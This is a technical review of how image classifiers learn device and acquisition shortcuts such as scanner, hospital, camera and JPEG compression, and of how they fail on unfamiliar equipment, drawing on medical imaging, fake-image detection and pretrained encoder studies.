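When pneumonia was equally common at the hospitals, the internal and external scores were almost the same. Unequal prevalence raised the internal score whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai can't be the whole reason. The models must have learned to use signs of which hospital an image came from. The evidence that this made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals for the Indiana AUC overlap considerably. The interval was 0.645 to 0.819 with equal prevalence and 0.552 to 0.730 with the largest excess of pneumonia at Mount Sinai.

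The hospitals differed in much more than equipment. Mount Sinai's patients averaged 63 years old and NIH's averaged 47. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels differed as well, because the program that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right also looked different from one hospital to another.

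The network could also recognise the hospital without the markers. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each and found that, on average, about 36 of the regions were each enough on their own for the network to recognise NIH with at least 95% certainty. Scanners, processing, compression and differences in the patients' bodies could all leave such widespread signs, and the study can't separate these causes.

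Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without a single error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers later discovered that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose files were stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. The make of the machine was therefore correlated with pneumonia even within one hospital, but the researchers did not test whether their pneumonia models used that correlation.

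### Hip fractures after matching the patients

Badgeley and colleagues had much more detailed records for 23,602 hip X-rays, also from Mount Sinai, of which about 3% showed a fracture. They trained simple models to predict 20 facts from each image. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for whether there was a fracture. The perfect score appears to cover only the two most common scanner models, because the researchers reduced such categories to their two most frequent values.

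Records of how the hospital had handled each patient predicted fractures better than the X-rays did. The records alone gave an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-rays did not improve it.

To find out whether the image model detected fractures or only things that went with them, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and changed which images without fractures they compared them with:

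| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar hospital records, including scanner | 0.52 |

After full matching, the confidence interval was 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. It had apparently learned nothing about fractures that helped once the patients and their care were similar.

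The result doesn't show how much of this was due to the scanner, because the last step of matching also covered variables such as the department, order priority, date and technician. Matching on symptoms had also already evened out the odds of fracture on the two main scanners, so the last step alone doesn't measure the scanner's share.

The model was also poorly suited to finding fractures. Its input was only 299 × 299 pixels, and its training set included only 572 images with fractures. The researchers did not retrain the pretrained network, but compressed its features for each image to the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images. For eight of those ten, the scanner model was the best predictor among the recorded variables. This design kept information about the scanner and may well have discarded the details that reveal a fine crack in a bone. The study shows that a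 model can reach an AUC of 0.78 without detecting the fracture, but a network retrained on higher-resolution images might have behaved differently.

William Gale and colleagues had built a second model in Adelaide from a larger collection of X-rays. When Badgeley's team repeated the matching on that model's test data, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model was trained on 45,786 images, 4,861 of them with fractures. A separate network first located the hip joint, and the fracture model then examined only that region, at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. This cropping also removed the edges of the X-ray, where markers and text often appear.

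The matched test doesn't fully rule out that the model relied on the scanner, because the researchers had fewer variables to match on. According to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the Adelaide data did not include the exact scanner models, so the matching probably didn't balance them. An external test on 81 X-rays from Stanford, in California, is more reassuring. The model's AUC there was 0.980, which would be surprising if it had depended mainly on Adelaide's equipment or routines.

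At Stanford, even this model's sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0% with the threshold chosen in Adelaide, so it missed 10 of the 40 fractures. The model still ranked the patients well, so the AUC stayed high, but it gave them lower scores. The study does not establish whether the scanners, the patients or something else caused this.

### Real photographs, generated images and JPEG

The same problem has affected programs that try to tell real photographs from AI-generated images, where the clue was JPEG compression. Most photographs are JPEG files, but researchers often save generated images as PNG files, which lose no detail. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six datasets for training or testing such detectors. In all six, most of the real images had been JPEG-compressed and the generated ones were PNG files.

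GenImage is a large collection that combines photographs from ImageNet with the output of eight image generators. Detectors trained on it became much less accurate when researchers compressed the generated test images, even at the high quality setting of 95. Most of the new errors were generated images that the detectors classified as real.

That result has two possible explanations. The detectors might have used JPEG marks as a sign of a real photograph, or compression might have destroyed the faint marks that generators leave. Real photographs contain no generator marks to destroy, so Grommelt and colleagues tested the two explanations by compressing real photographs of faces that were available as PNG files. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of the uncompressed faces as real, compared with 94.8% at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Compression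 itself evidently made the detector more likely to classify a photograph as real.

The researchers then trained new detectors with JPEG quality 96 for both classes. On test images compressed at quality 95, average accuracy across the generators rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. In a further experiment, they also chose real and generated images of similar size. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one network design and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. This gain of 11 to 12 points, the paper's best-known result, came from fixing compression and size together. Fixing compression alone improved accuracy on other generators only slightly when the test images were not compressed further.

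Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, ran a cleaner test by reversing the link. They trained detectors on 800 real photographs and 800 matching generated images. For one detector they compressed only the real images, for another only the generated images, and for a third they compressed images of both classes at random quality settings. They then measured how compressing a test image changed the probability that a detector gave to its being generated, averaged over a range of quality settings:

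| Compressed in training | Change for real images | Change for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Only real images | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated images | +0.62 | +0.25 |
| Both, at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |

The direction of the change depended on which class was JPEG-compressed in the training data. Damage to the generators' marks could not explain this, because the test images were compressed the same way in each case.

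Ricker and colleagues also tested six published detectors. For each one, they added the average changes for real and generated images and took the absolute value, so 0 means no systematic shift towards either answer and 2 is the maximum. For JPEG compression, a detector called AIDE scored 1.07 and the other five scored between 0.08 and 0.28. AIDE had trained on ImageNet photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, two of the sources in GenImage. Compression made it much more likely to call any image real, yet its accuracy and AUC on this dataset improved on average, so those two measures alone would not have revealed the problem.

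A shift of this kind does not prove that a detector learned from mismatched files. Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE may be sensitive to JPEG because it relies on fine detail, which compression removes. Detecting generated images is unusual because it depends on faint marks left by a camera or a generator, which compression also alters. Marks left by processing are irrelevant to recognizing an object such as a shampoo bottle.

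B-Free had the lowest score, 0.08. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) introduced this detector in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*. They trained it to distinguish real photographs from generated images made from those same photographs. They also trace the underlying problem back to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the edited and unedited photographs in a dataset had different JPEG qualities.

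Training sets still commonly store real and fake images in different file formats, but not every detector trained on them depends on the mismatch. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) paired JPEG photographs with PNG fakes in its main experiments. When the researchers retrained their detector with PNG files for both classes, it still performed well on PNG images and at two levels of JPEG compression. This is good evidence that the detector was not simply relying on file format, provided the real images had never been JPEGs. A JPEG saved as a PNG keeps its compression marks, and Grommelt and colleagues found many such files in one widely used dataset.

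The mismatch can also make it impossible to know why a detector fails. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test collection in which all the real images use one JPEG quantisation table and all the generated images use another, so a program could distinguish them by the file headers alone. The detectors did much worse on a second collection, and the researchers could not tell whether this was because the compression clue was gone or because the kinds of image were new. They had not yet repeated the test with identical compression.

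*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that the file-format confound distorted the scores of detectors that had never been trained to separate real from generated images. Heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve one detector, raising its AUC by 0.022. After the researchers re-saved every image at quality 95, the improvement was only 0.011, nearly all of it from one generator, BigGAN. The detectors still performed much better on some generators than on others, so file formats had not caused those differences.

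Saving every image in the same way is now a common precaution. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) used identical JPEG quantisation tables for its whole dataset. This removes the difference in the file headers but may not remove the one in the pixels, because a photograph that was already a JPEG has then been compressed twice and a generated PNG only once. Grommelt and colleagues warn that a detector might learn to recognise the second compression.

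## Failures on unfamiliar equipment without a device-label correlation

A classifier can fail on a new device even if device and label were uncorrelated in its training data. The simplest case is a training set from a single scanner. The classifier cannot have learned the scanner as a shortcut, because every image came from the same one, but it can still fail on images from other scanners because its training data included none of them.

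### Two kinds of shift

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing classifiers on data from new sources, includes a notation that makes the distinction clearer. It divides the data into domains, such as hospitals or cameras, and treats the training distribution as a mixture of them:

P_train = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_D P_D

Here P_d is the distribution of images and labels in domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the data. In "domain generalization", none of the test domains appear in the training data. In "subpopulation shift", all of them do, but their shares differ between training and test.

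If each device is a domain, a shift to an unfamiliar device is a case of domain generalization. A correlation shift is harder to describe this way, because when a phone starts to photograph a different mix of bottles, its distribution P_d changes, and not only its share q_d. The shift becomes a change in shares if each combination of phone and manufacturer is its own domain. For example, two phones and two manufacturers give four domains, which might have shares of 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% in training. Moving to 25% each breaks the link between phone and manufacturer without adding any new kind of picture. A new phone adds kinds of picture that had zero share in training, so no reweighting of the training set can make up for them.

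One of the *WILDS* datasets combines the two shifts. It contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, motion-activated cameras that ecologists leave in the wild, and the task is to name the animal. A standard network's macro F1 score, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones, was 47.0 out of 100 on traps included in the training set and 31.0 on new traps. Each trap has its own background and its own regular animals, so a network can learn to associate a place with a species. A new trap is unfamiliar and also breaks that association, and the 16-point drop doesn't separate the two effects.

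### How a new device causes errors

Suppose a program labels a patch of tissue as a tumour if its average brightness is below 110. On the training scanner, tumour patches average 100 and healthy ones 120, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. The program classifies 84% of the patches in each class correctly.

A new scanner adds 10 to every pixel. A tumour patch that used to measure 104 now measures 114, which is above the threshold of 110, so the program classifies it as healthy. Tumour patches now average 110, so the program misses half of them. It correctly classifies 98% of healthy patches, which now average 130. With equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches, accuracy falls from 84% to 74%. The AUC stays at 0.92 because the order of the patches has not changed, and raising the threshold to 120 restores the original accuracy.

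A change in contrast can do more damage. If another scanner halves every pixel's distance from a mid-grey of 128, tumour patches average 114 and healthy ones 124, with a standard deviation of 5. The program then finds only 21% of the tumours. The AUC is still 0.92, and moving the threshold to 119 would restore the program's accuracy.

A scanner can also remove detail. Suppose the averages stay at 100 and 120, but extra noise doubles the standard deviation to 20. The best possible threshold is then right for only 69% of patches, and the AUC falls to 0.76. Retraining a program that uses only brightness can't bring back the lost accuracy.

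Real networks use many features at once, and their behaviour outside the range of the training images can be arbitrary. Suppose every training patch measured between 70 and 150. The rules "below 110" and "between 70 and 110" give identical answers in training, but opposite answers for a patch that measures 60 on a darker scanner. This may explain how D'Amour and colleagues' ten retinal models matched each other on familiar cameras but differed on a new one.

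### An eye-scan program on a second scanner

Retraining part of a system can help show whether a new device has removed detail or only changed how images look. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) did this in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* with a program for optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with reflected near-infrared light.

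Their program has two stages. A segmentation network turns the scan into a map of 15 classes, covering healthy tissue, signs of disease and image artefacts. A second network receives only this map and recommends one of four referral decisions, from "urgent" to "observation only". The researchers trained the first stage on 877 partly hand-labelled scans from one type of Topcon scanner, and the second on maps from 14,884 scans with known referral decisions.

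On 997 new patients scanned with the same type of machine, the program made 55 wrong recommendations, an error rate of 5.5%. The two best of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% using the scans alone. On scans of 116 patients from a different manufacturer's machine, the Heidelberg Spectralis, the program's error rate was 46.6%. The segmentation network had labelled the unfamiliar-looking tissue as additional layers of the retina. The program runs five versions of this network, and their maps of a single scan differed widely.

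To fix it, the researchers hand-labelled parts of 152 other Spectralis scans and retrained the segmentation network on scans from both machines, without changing the second stage. The program then made 4 errors on the same 116 patients (3.4%). With so few patients, this is not significantly different from 5.5%.

The patients were the same before and after, so an unusual mix of diseases can't explain the original failure. The Spectralis scans also contained enough detail, and the second stage didn't need training on new referral decisions. The failure must therefore have come from how tissues looked in the new machine's scans.

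The size of such a failure depends on the machine. On 61 scans from a third type of scanner, made by Carl Zeiss Meditec, the original program had an error rate of only 16.4%. Retraining with six hand-labelled scans reduced it to 9.8%, a difference of just four patients. An internal test would not have revealed any of this. On the Topcon scans, the two-stage design and an ordinary network that went straight from scan to referral both had an error rate of 5.5%.

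### Chest X-rays with equal classes on every machine

In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 chest X-rays from one Fujifilm model at one Spanish hospital to detect COVID-19. They balanced the labels in four test sets of 94 images each, with half the images from patients with COVID-19 and half from people without it.

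| Test images | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| First hospital, same Fujifilm model | (baseline) |
| Second hospital, same Fujifilm model | −0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream | −0.189 |
| Second hospital, General Electric | −0.335 |

The network did no better than chance on the General Electric images. The researchers think the main reason is the machine's response function, the curve that converts X-ray exposure into pixel values. This curve is logarithmic on the Fujifilm and Carestream machines and linear on the General Electric one. Exposures of 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced on a logarithmic curve, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.5 and 1. On a linear curve, the same exposures become 0, 0.09 and 1. The researchers rescaled every image to this range, but this can't undo a difference in the shape of the curve.

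This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only one linear machine, which also had its own image processing. The test sets were small, and the 94 Carestream images seem to have come from only 44 patients.

When a program grouped the test images by the network's features, it formed one group for each manufacturer and did not separate sick patients from healthy ones. The network had trained on images from a single model of machine, so differences between machines could not have helped it predict labels during training. Such differences can evidently dominate a network's features anyway.

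In this study, adding images from a second machine to the training set lowered performance on images from the first. The researchers trained another network on 202 Fujifilm images from both hospitals and 98 General Electric images. Its AUC on Fujifilm images from the first hospital was 0.080 lower than the original network's. Part of this loss may reflect the smaller number of Fujifilm images in training.

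### From Canon to Nikon

A change of camera can affect some diagnoses much more than others. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, used retinal photographs from a Brazilian collection of 8,524 patients. A network pretrained on 75,000 retinal photographs turned each picture into a list of features. Tang left that network unchanged and trained five kinds of simple classifier on features from Canon pictures only, at four image sizes, for 12 tasks. The table gives the AUC on new Canon pictures and on Nikon pictures, with 95% confidence intervals, for the classifier and image size that did best in internal validation.

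| Task | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 (0.916–0.963) | 0.946 (0.932–0.957) |
| Macular oedema (swelling) | 0.952 (0.928–0.975) | 0.952 (0.931–0.965) |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 (0.961–0.987) | 0.909 (0.857–0.948) |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 0.864 (0.809–0.909) | 0.690 (0.635–0.745) |
| Haemorrhage (bleeding) | 0.804 (0.670–0.891) | 0.569 (0.451–0.716) |

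The fall for haemorrhage is the largest but also the least certain, because the two intervals overlap and the result depends on the classifier. At the smallest image size, the score of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell only from 0.785 to 0.749. The evidence is stronger for hypertensive retinopathy, where the intervals are well apart.

Even there, the camera may not be the cause. Specialists had judged 18.6% of the Nikon pictures inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones. Most of the difference came from the image field, the part of the retina that the picture covers, which was unsatisfactory in 15.8% of Nikon pictures and 4.8% of Canon pictures. Focus was about equally good. Framing depends on the operator and the patient as well as the equipment, and Tang concludes that the effects of camera and image quality can't be fully separated with these data.

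The results for staging diabetic retinopathy, which means grading its severity on a five-step scale, are the most surprising. Tang scored this task with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the specialists' grades and penalises large errors most. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At an image size of 672 × 672 pixels, the scores were:

| Classifier | Canon | Nikon |
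|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.662 | 0.716 |
| Logistic regression | 0.637 | 0.503 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.574 | 0.350 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.329 | 0.130 |
| Random forest | 0.203 | 0.018 |

The support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, scored higher on Nikon pictures at all four image sizes. Its intervals overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance, but it clearly did not collapse as the tree-based classifiers did. All five classifiers received the same features, so the Nikon pictures must have contained enough information to grade the disease, and lost detail can't be the main reason the others failed.

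A shifted threshold would fit the figures better. At this image size, gradient-boosted trees detected diabetic retinopathy about equally well on both cameras, with AUCs of 0.919 and 0.924. Unlike AUC, kappa depends on the thresholds a classifier uses to separate grades. But a different mix of grades among the Nikon patients could also have changed kappa.

A developer who chose a classifier by its Canon results would have chosen badly for Nikon pictures. Gradient-boosted trees at 392 × 392 pixels had the highest staging score on Canon pictures, 0.692, but scored 0.527 on Nikon pictures. The support vector machine at the same size scored 0.635 on Canon pictures and 0.705 on Nikon pictures.

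### Changing the settings of one camera

The same camera can produce unfamiliar images if its settings change. For the test set of ImageNet-ES, Baek and colleagues used one camera to rephotograph 1,000 pictures. They photographed each picture with 27 manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture and five times on automatic exposure, both with the lights on and with them off. Every combination covers the same 1,000 pictures, so the settings don't predict the label in the test set.

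A picture on a screen gives off its own light, so the room's lighting has less effect on it. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore added ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains 192,000 pictures of subjects that emit no light, taken under six lighting arrangements. The table gives the accuracy of four networks on both collections. "Manual" is the average over all 27 combinations.

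| Network | Originals | ES, automatic | ES, manual | Diverse, automatic | Diverse, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 21.8% | 14.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

The first two networks were trained only on ImageNet, while OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g were trained on far larger web collections. With the best manual setting, ResNet-50 reached 80.1% on ImageNet-ES. Photographing a screen therefore accounts for at most about six percentage points of its lost accuracy, and most of the drop under automatic exposure must come from the camera settings.

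In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to lost detail. In their tests, CLIP, a network that matches pictures to descriptions, correctly classified 87.6% of the original pictures, but only 49.0% of the automatically exposed pictures in ImageNet-ES and 37.7% of those in Diverse. Methods that adapt to each picture after it is taken raised the last two figures to at most 58.2% and 41.7%. The researchers argue that software often can't recover light that the sensor never recorded.

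Lost detail can explain only some of these failures. ResNet-50 recognised 32.2% of the automatically exposed pictures, but DINOv2-g recognised 84.3% of the same pictures, so most of them still showed the object clearly enough. Baek and colleagues also noticed that people found some pictures from the worst settings easier to interpret than some from the best. For those pictures at least, the networks seem not to have learned to handle the way the object looked. Lost detail is a more plausible explanation in Diverse, where even DINOv2-g failed on more than a third of the automatically exposed pictures.

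A shortcut may also have contributed, since certain subjects can be correlated with certain settings in web photographs. The balanced test makes such a correlation useless but doesn't show whether the networks had learned one.

### Why out-of-distribution detectors miss these changes

An out-of-distribution detector scores how well each image fits the training data, so that users can disregard the classifier's answer when the fit is poor. Baek and colleagues tested five detectors with EfficientNet-B0. The detectors gave clearly different scores to ordinary photographs and to pictures of textures outside the known categories, but the scores for ImageNet-ES images were spread over the whole range between those two groups.

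Some spread is reasonable, since a slightly dark picture may still be easy to classify. So the researchers also checked whether the detectors accepted the pictures that the classifier got right and rejected those it got wrong. ViM was the best of the five at spotting unfamiliar categories, but its scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and it accepted many pictures from settings where the classifier's accuracy was close to zero.

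The likely reason is that designers built recent detectors to flag objects outside the known categories, such as a texture shown to a classifier of animals. A badly exposed photo of a dog still shows a known category, but it differs from the training pictures in brightness, noise and sharpness. A detector that looks for new kinds of object can miss such differences.

An older and simpler method did better. It uses the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any category. Baek and colleagues found the same with three networks in 2025. Four detectors gave overlapping scores to right and wrong answers, while confidence separated them more clearly. A classifier can still be confident and wrong. In the brightness example, a program whose confidence grew with distance from the threshold would be quite confident that a tumour patch with a brightness of 125 was healthy.

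### Five phones photographing the same screen

Overall accuracy can hide how much the choice of device matters. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues fixed five phones in place in a dark room and photographed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks shown on a screen. They then classified the photographs with MobileNetV2, a network pretrained on ImageNet.

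The classifier's accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the pictures, it was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. The researchers call this share the instability. Accuracy can be similar across phones despite this instability because the errors fall on different pictures. For example, if the classifier gets 60 of 100 pictures right with each of two phones, but only 53 of those pictures are the same, it gets 14 pictures right with only one of the phones.

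The 14–17% figure is for five phones, which give more chances for results to differ than two do. For the Samsung and iPhone alone, instability was about 7% after the researchers had further trained the network in the ordinary way on Samsung photographs. Neither figure counts pictures to which the network gave only wrong labels, even if those labels differed, so the share with different labels is probably higher.

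To look for causes, the researchers processed the raw files from these two phones in several ways on a computer:

| What they changed | Instability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 7.6% | 54.0–54.5% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 9.7% | 53.9–55.2% |
| Program that converts the raw file | 14.1% | 50.0% or 54.8% |

The researchers could not swap the phones' own image processors, so they used the two conversion programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins. The result suggests that on-board processing matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure the difference between any two real phones. When different phones ran the network on identical image files, the instability was only 0.64%. It disappeared when the files were PNGs, so the phones probably decoded JPEGs slightly differently.

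For most of the unstable pictures, the network had low confidence in both its right and wrong answers. These pictures were probably close to a decision boundary, like the patch that moved from 104 to 114, so a small change could switch their labels. Two photographs taken a second apart on the same phone could also receive different labels, but this was much less common than disagreement between phones.

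A new phone does not always noticeably reduce accuracy. Jackson and colleagues' networks for classifying bottles performed well on images from unseen phones when phone and bottle manufacturer had been unrelated in the training data.

### New hospitals in pathology

In pathology, the best-known test of unfamiliar sources is the *WILDS* version of Camelyon17. It contains about 450,000 small patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Networks train on patches from three hospitals, and patches from the other two serve as external tests.

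In 2020, a standard network trained from scratch correctly classified an average of 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% from the fourth hospital and 70.3% from the fifth, across ten random seeds. At the fifth hospital, the standard deviation between seeds was 6.4 percentage points, so the seed alone could make a large difference. When the researchers chose the training settings that did best at the training hospitals, accuracy at those hospitals rose to 98.7% but accuracy at the fifth fell to 65.8%.

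Most of the accuracy gap at the fifth hospital came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with its images, rather than from its patches being harder to classify. When the researchers moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a small amount of local data removed much of the gap.

The hospitals differed in more than their scanners. *WILDS* cites earlier work that found staining was the main difference, and the patients may have differed too. The researchers also chose the fifth hospital for its visually distinctive patches, so the five are not a random sample.

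Hospital and label may also have been related in training. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and *WILDS* both describe their Camelyon17 training and test sets as class-balanced, but only for each set as a whole. The three training hospitals could have had different shares of tumour patches that averaged out to 50%, and a network could then have learned to use the hospital as a clue. The improvement from one added slide doesn't rule this out.

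The standard method was no more reliable when *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated it with the same network design and twice as many passes through the training data. Accuracy was 96.6% on new patches from the three training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two hospitals. These figures are for a small network trained from scratch, not for the large pathology models that developers now pretrain on many more slides.

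### What each kind of failure predicts

Changing the mix of patients on a familiar device helps distinguish a shortcut from the other failures. Suppose a scanner that used to scan mostly sick patients now scans equal numbers of sick and healthy ones, and each group's images look the same as before. Any classifier's sensitivity and specificity on that scanner then stay the same. But a classifier that uses the scanner as a shortcut has high sensitivity and low specificity there, so its accuracy falls as the share of healthy patients grows. A classifier that recognises both groups equally well keeps its accuracy.

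Balancing the training set so that every device has the same mix of labels makes the shortcut useless for predicting labels in training, but it doesn't add images from other devices. In the table, the new device has equal numbers of each class.

| Kind of failure | New device | Known device with changed class balance | Balanced training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device shortcut | Answers depend on which training device the images resemble | Accuracy falls as the device's former minority class grows | Largely prevents the failure |
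| New device changes how objects look | Errors may favour one class; retraining or a new threshold can help | Little change if the classifier recognises both classes equally well | Does not prevent the failure |
| New device removes detail | Accuracy falls, and retraining can't fully restore it | Little change if the classifier recognises both classes equally well | Does not prevent the failure |

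## Device traces in large pretrained encoders

Moving one slide from the fifth Camelyon17 hospital into the training set removed much of the accuracy gap there, so enough variety in training might remove the whole problem. Pretrained encoders are a good test of this because they have already been trained on millions or even billions of images. An encoder is a network that turns any image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then train a small classifier on the embeddings, usually without changing the encoder.

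Web images come from a huge range of cameras, but training on them has not made encoders insensitive to the camera. The output of many encoders contains information about the type of camera that took a picture, and in unfavourable conditions this information changes the predictions. In ordinary conditions, the loss of accuracy is often small.

### Three kinds of encoder

Ramos and colleagues compared 47 encoders of three kinds:

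- Label-supervised encoders learn to name the category of each picture, here on versions of ImageNet.
- For self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2, a program makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and the network learns to give both copies similar embeddings.
- Image-text encoders, such as CLIP, learn from web pictures and their captions. A second network turns captions into embeddings, and training brings each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions.

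The image-text training objective shows how a device trace could be useful. Take N pictures with their captions, and let s_ij be the similarity between the embeddings of picture i and caption j. CLIP's loss for picture i is:

−log[ exp(s_ii/τ) / (exp(s_i1/τ) + … + exp(s_iN/τ)) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. (A matching term covers the captions.) A network that cannot tell the captions apart has a loss of log N. Suppose the traces of a long lens let it rule out half of the captions, because people rarely photograph those subjects from far away. The loss falls by log 2, or 0.69, before the network has recognised a single object.

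### Reading the camera from an embedding

To find out what the embeddings contain, Ramos and colleagues first altered ImageNet pictures. For instance, they saved each picture at one of six JPEG settings and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding. With some image-text encoders, the classifier predicted JPEG setting, amount of sharpening and amount of resizing with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance for JPEG and 33% for the other two. Self-supervised encoders generally gave the lowest accuracy.

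Cameras are harder to study, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the camera and settings recorded in each file. No photographer had pictures in both the training set and the test set. The researchers then covered the central 95% of every picture, which left a frame about three pixels wide on a 224 × 224 input, too little for the encoders to recognise objects.

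The classifier had to identify the camera's manufacturer from this frame, choosing among nine, so random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 20% with every image-text encoder, 25% with many and 30% with some. Some label-supervised encoders did not reach 20%, and no self-supervised encoder passed 30%. Jackson and colleagues' phone-recognising networks scored far higher, but they were trained for that task, on whole pictures from only five phones.

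Information about the camera in an embedding does not necessarily affect the model's answers. Some of Bender and colleagues' photoacoustic models carried such information harmlessly. Ramos and colleagues therefore looked at which photographs an encoder places close together. With one version of CLIP, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54.1% for DINOv2. About half would match by chance. The photographs were not masked in this test, so part of CLIP's figure may reflect what people photograph with their phones.

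### When a trace changes the answer

The next experiment used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the labelled pictures whose embeddings are most similar to the test picture's and takes the most common label among them (ten pictures for ImageNet). For every test picture, Ramos and colleagues prepared the labelled pictures afresh, in five ways:

| Arrangement | Processing of the correct category's pictures | Processing of other categories' pictures | Effect on accuracy |
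|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | Same as the test picture | Same as the test picture | (baseline) |
| All different | Different | Different | Usually slightly lower |
| Correct category matches | Same | Different | Higher for sensitive encoders |
| Other categories match | Different | Same | Lower for sensitive encoders |
| Mixed | Random | Random | Usually slightly lower |

Suppose that belonging to the same category adds 0.10 to the similarity of two pictures, and sharing a JPEG setting adds 0.03. The correct category then leads by 0.10 when all the pictures share a setting, by 0.13 when only its own pictures share the test picture's setting, and by 0.07 when only the other categories' pictures do, so the classifier is right each time. But if the test picture is an unusual picture of a dog, whose category gives it a lead of only 0.02, the lead falls to −0.01 in the last case and the classifier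 gets it wrong.

The same arithmetic explains why the mixed arrangement, which Ramos and colleagues consider more realistic, does little harm. With six JPEG settings, about a sixth of the pictures in every category share the test picture's setting, so the correct category gets the extra 0.03 as often as any other.

JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive. The effect can be modest for an ordinary encoder, even between the two extreme arrangements. Stojnić and colleagues measured a gap of 2.7 percentage points for JPEG and 4.2 for resizing with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

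Real cameras can have a larger effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture, the encoder had to find the other picture of the same object or scene among many candidates. In the easier version, every candidate came from the other type of camera. In the harder version, the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query, so only the right answer had a different type of trace.

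Every encoder did worse in the harder version. The image-text encoders lost the most, and one that was nearly always right in the easier version could fall below 85% accuracy. The wrong candidates showed different scenes, so the camera must sometimes have affected the result more than the subject did. But the test is deliberately unfavourable. Nearly all the phones dated from 2018 or later and the other cameras from 2004 to 2014, so they differ much more than two recent phones do.

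### Measuring the link in the training data

Stojnić and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Ramos's, suspected that encoders learn these traces as shortcuts, because some subjects tend to come with particular cameras, settings or compression. To measure such links they used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for two unrelated categories to 1 for the strongest possible link. It compares O, the number of images with a given combination of setting and class, with E, the number expected if settings and classes were unrelated:

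χ² = sum over all combinations of (O − E)² / E

V = √[ χ² / (n · (m − 1)) ]

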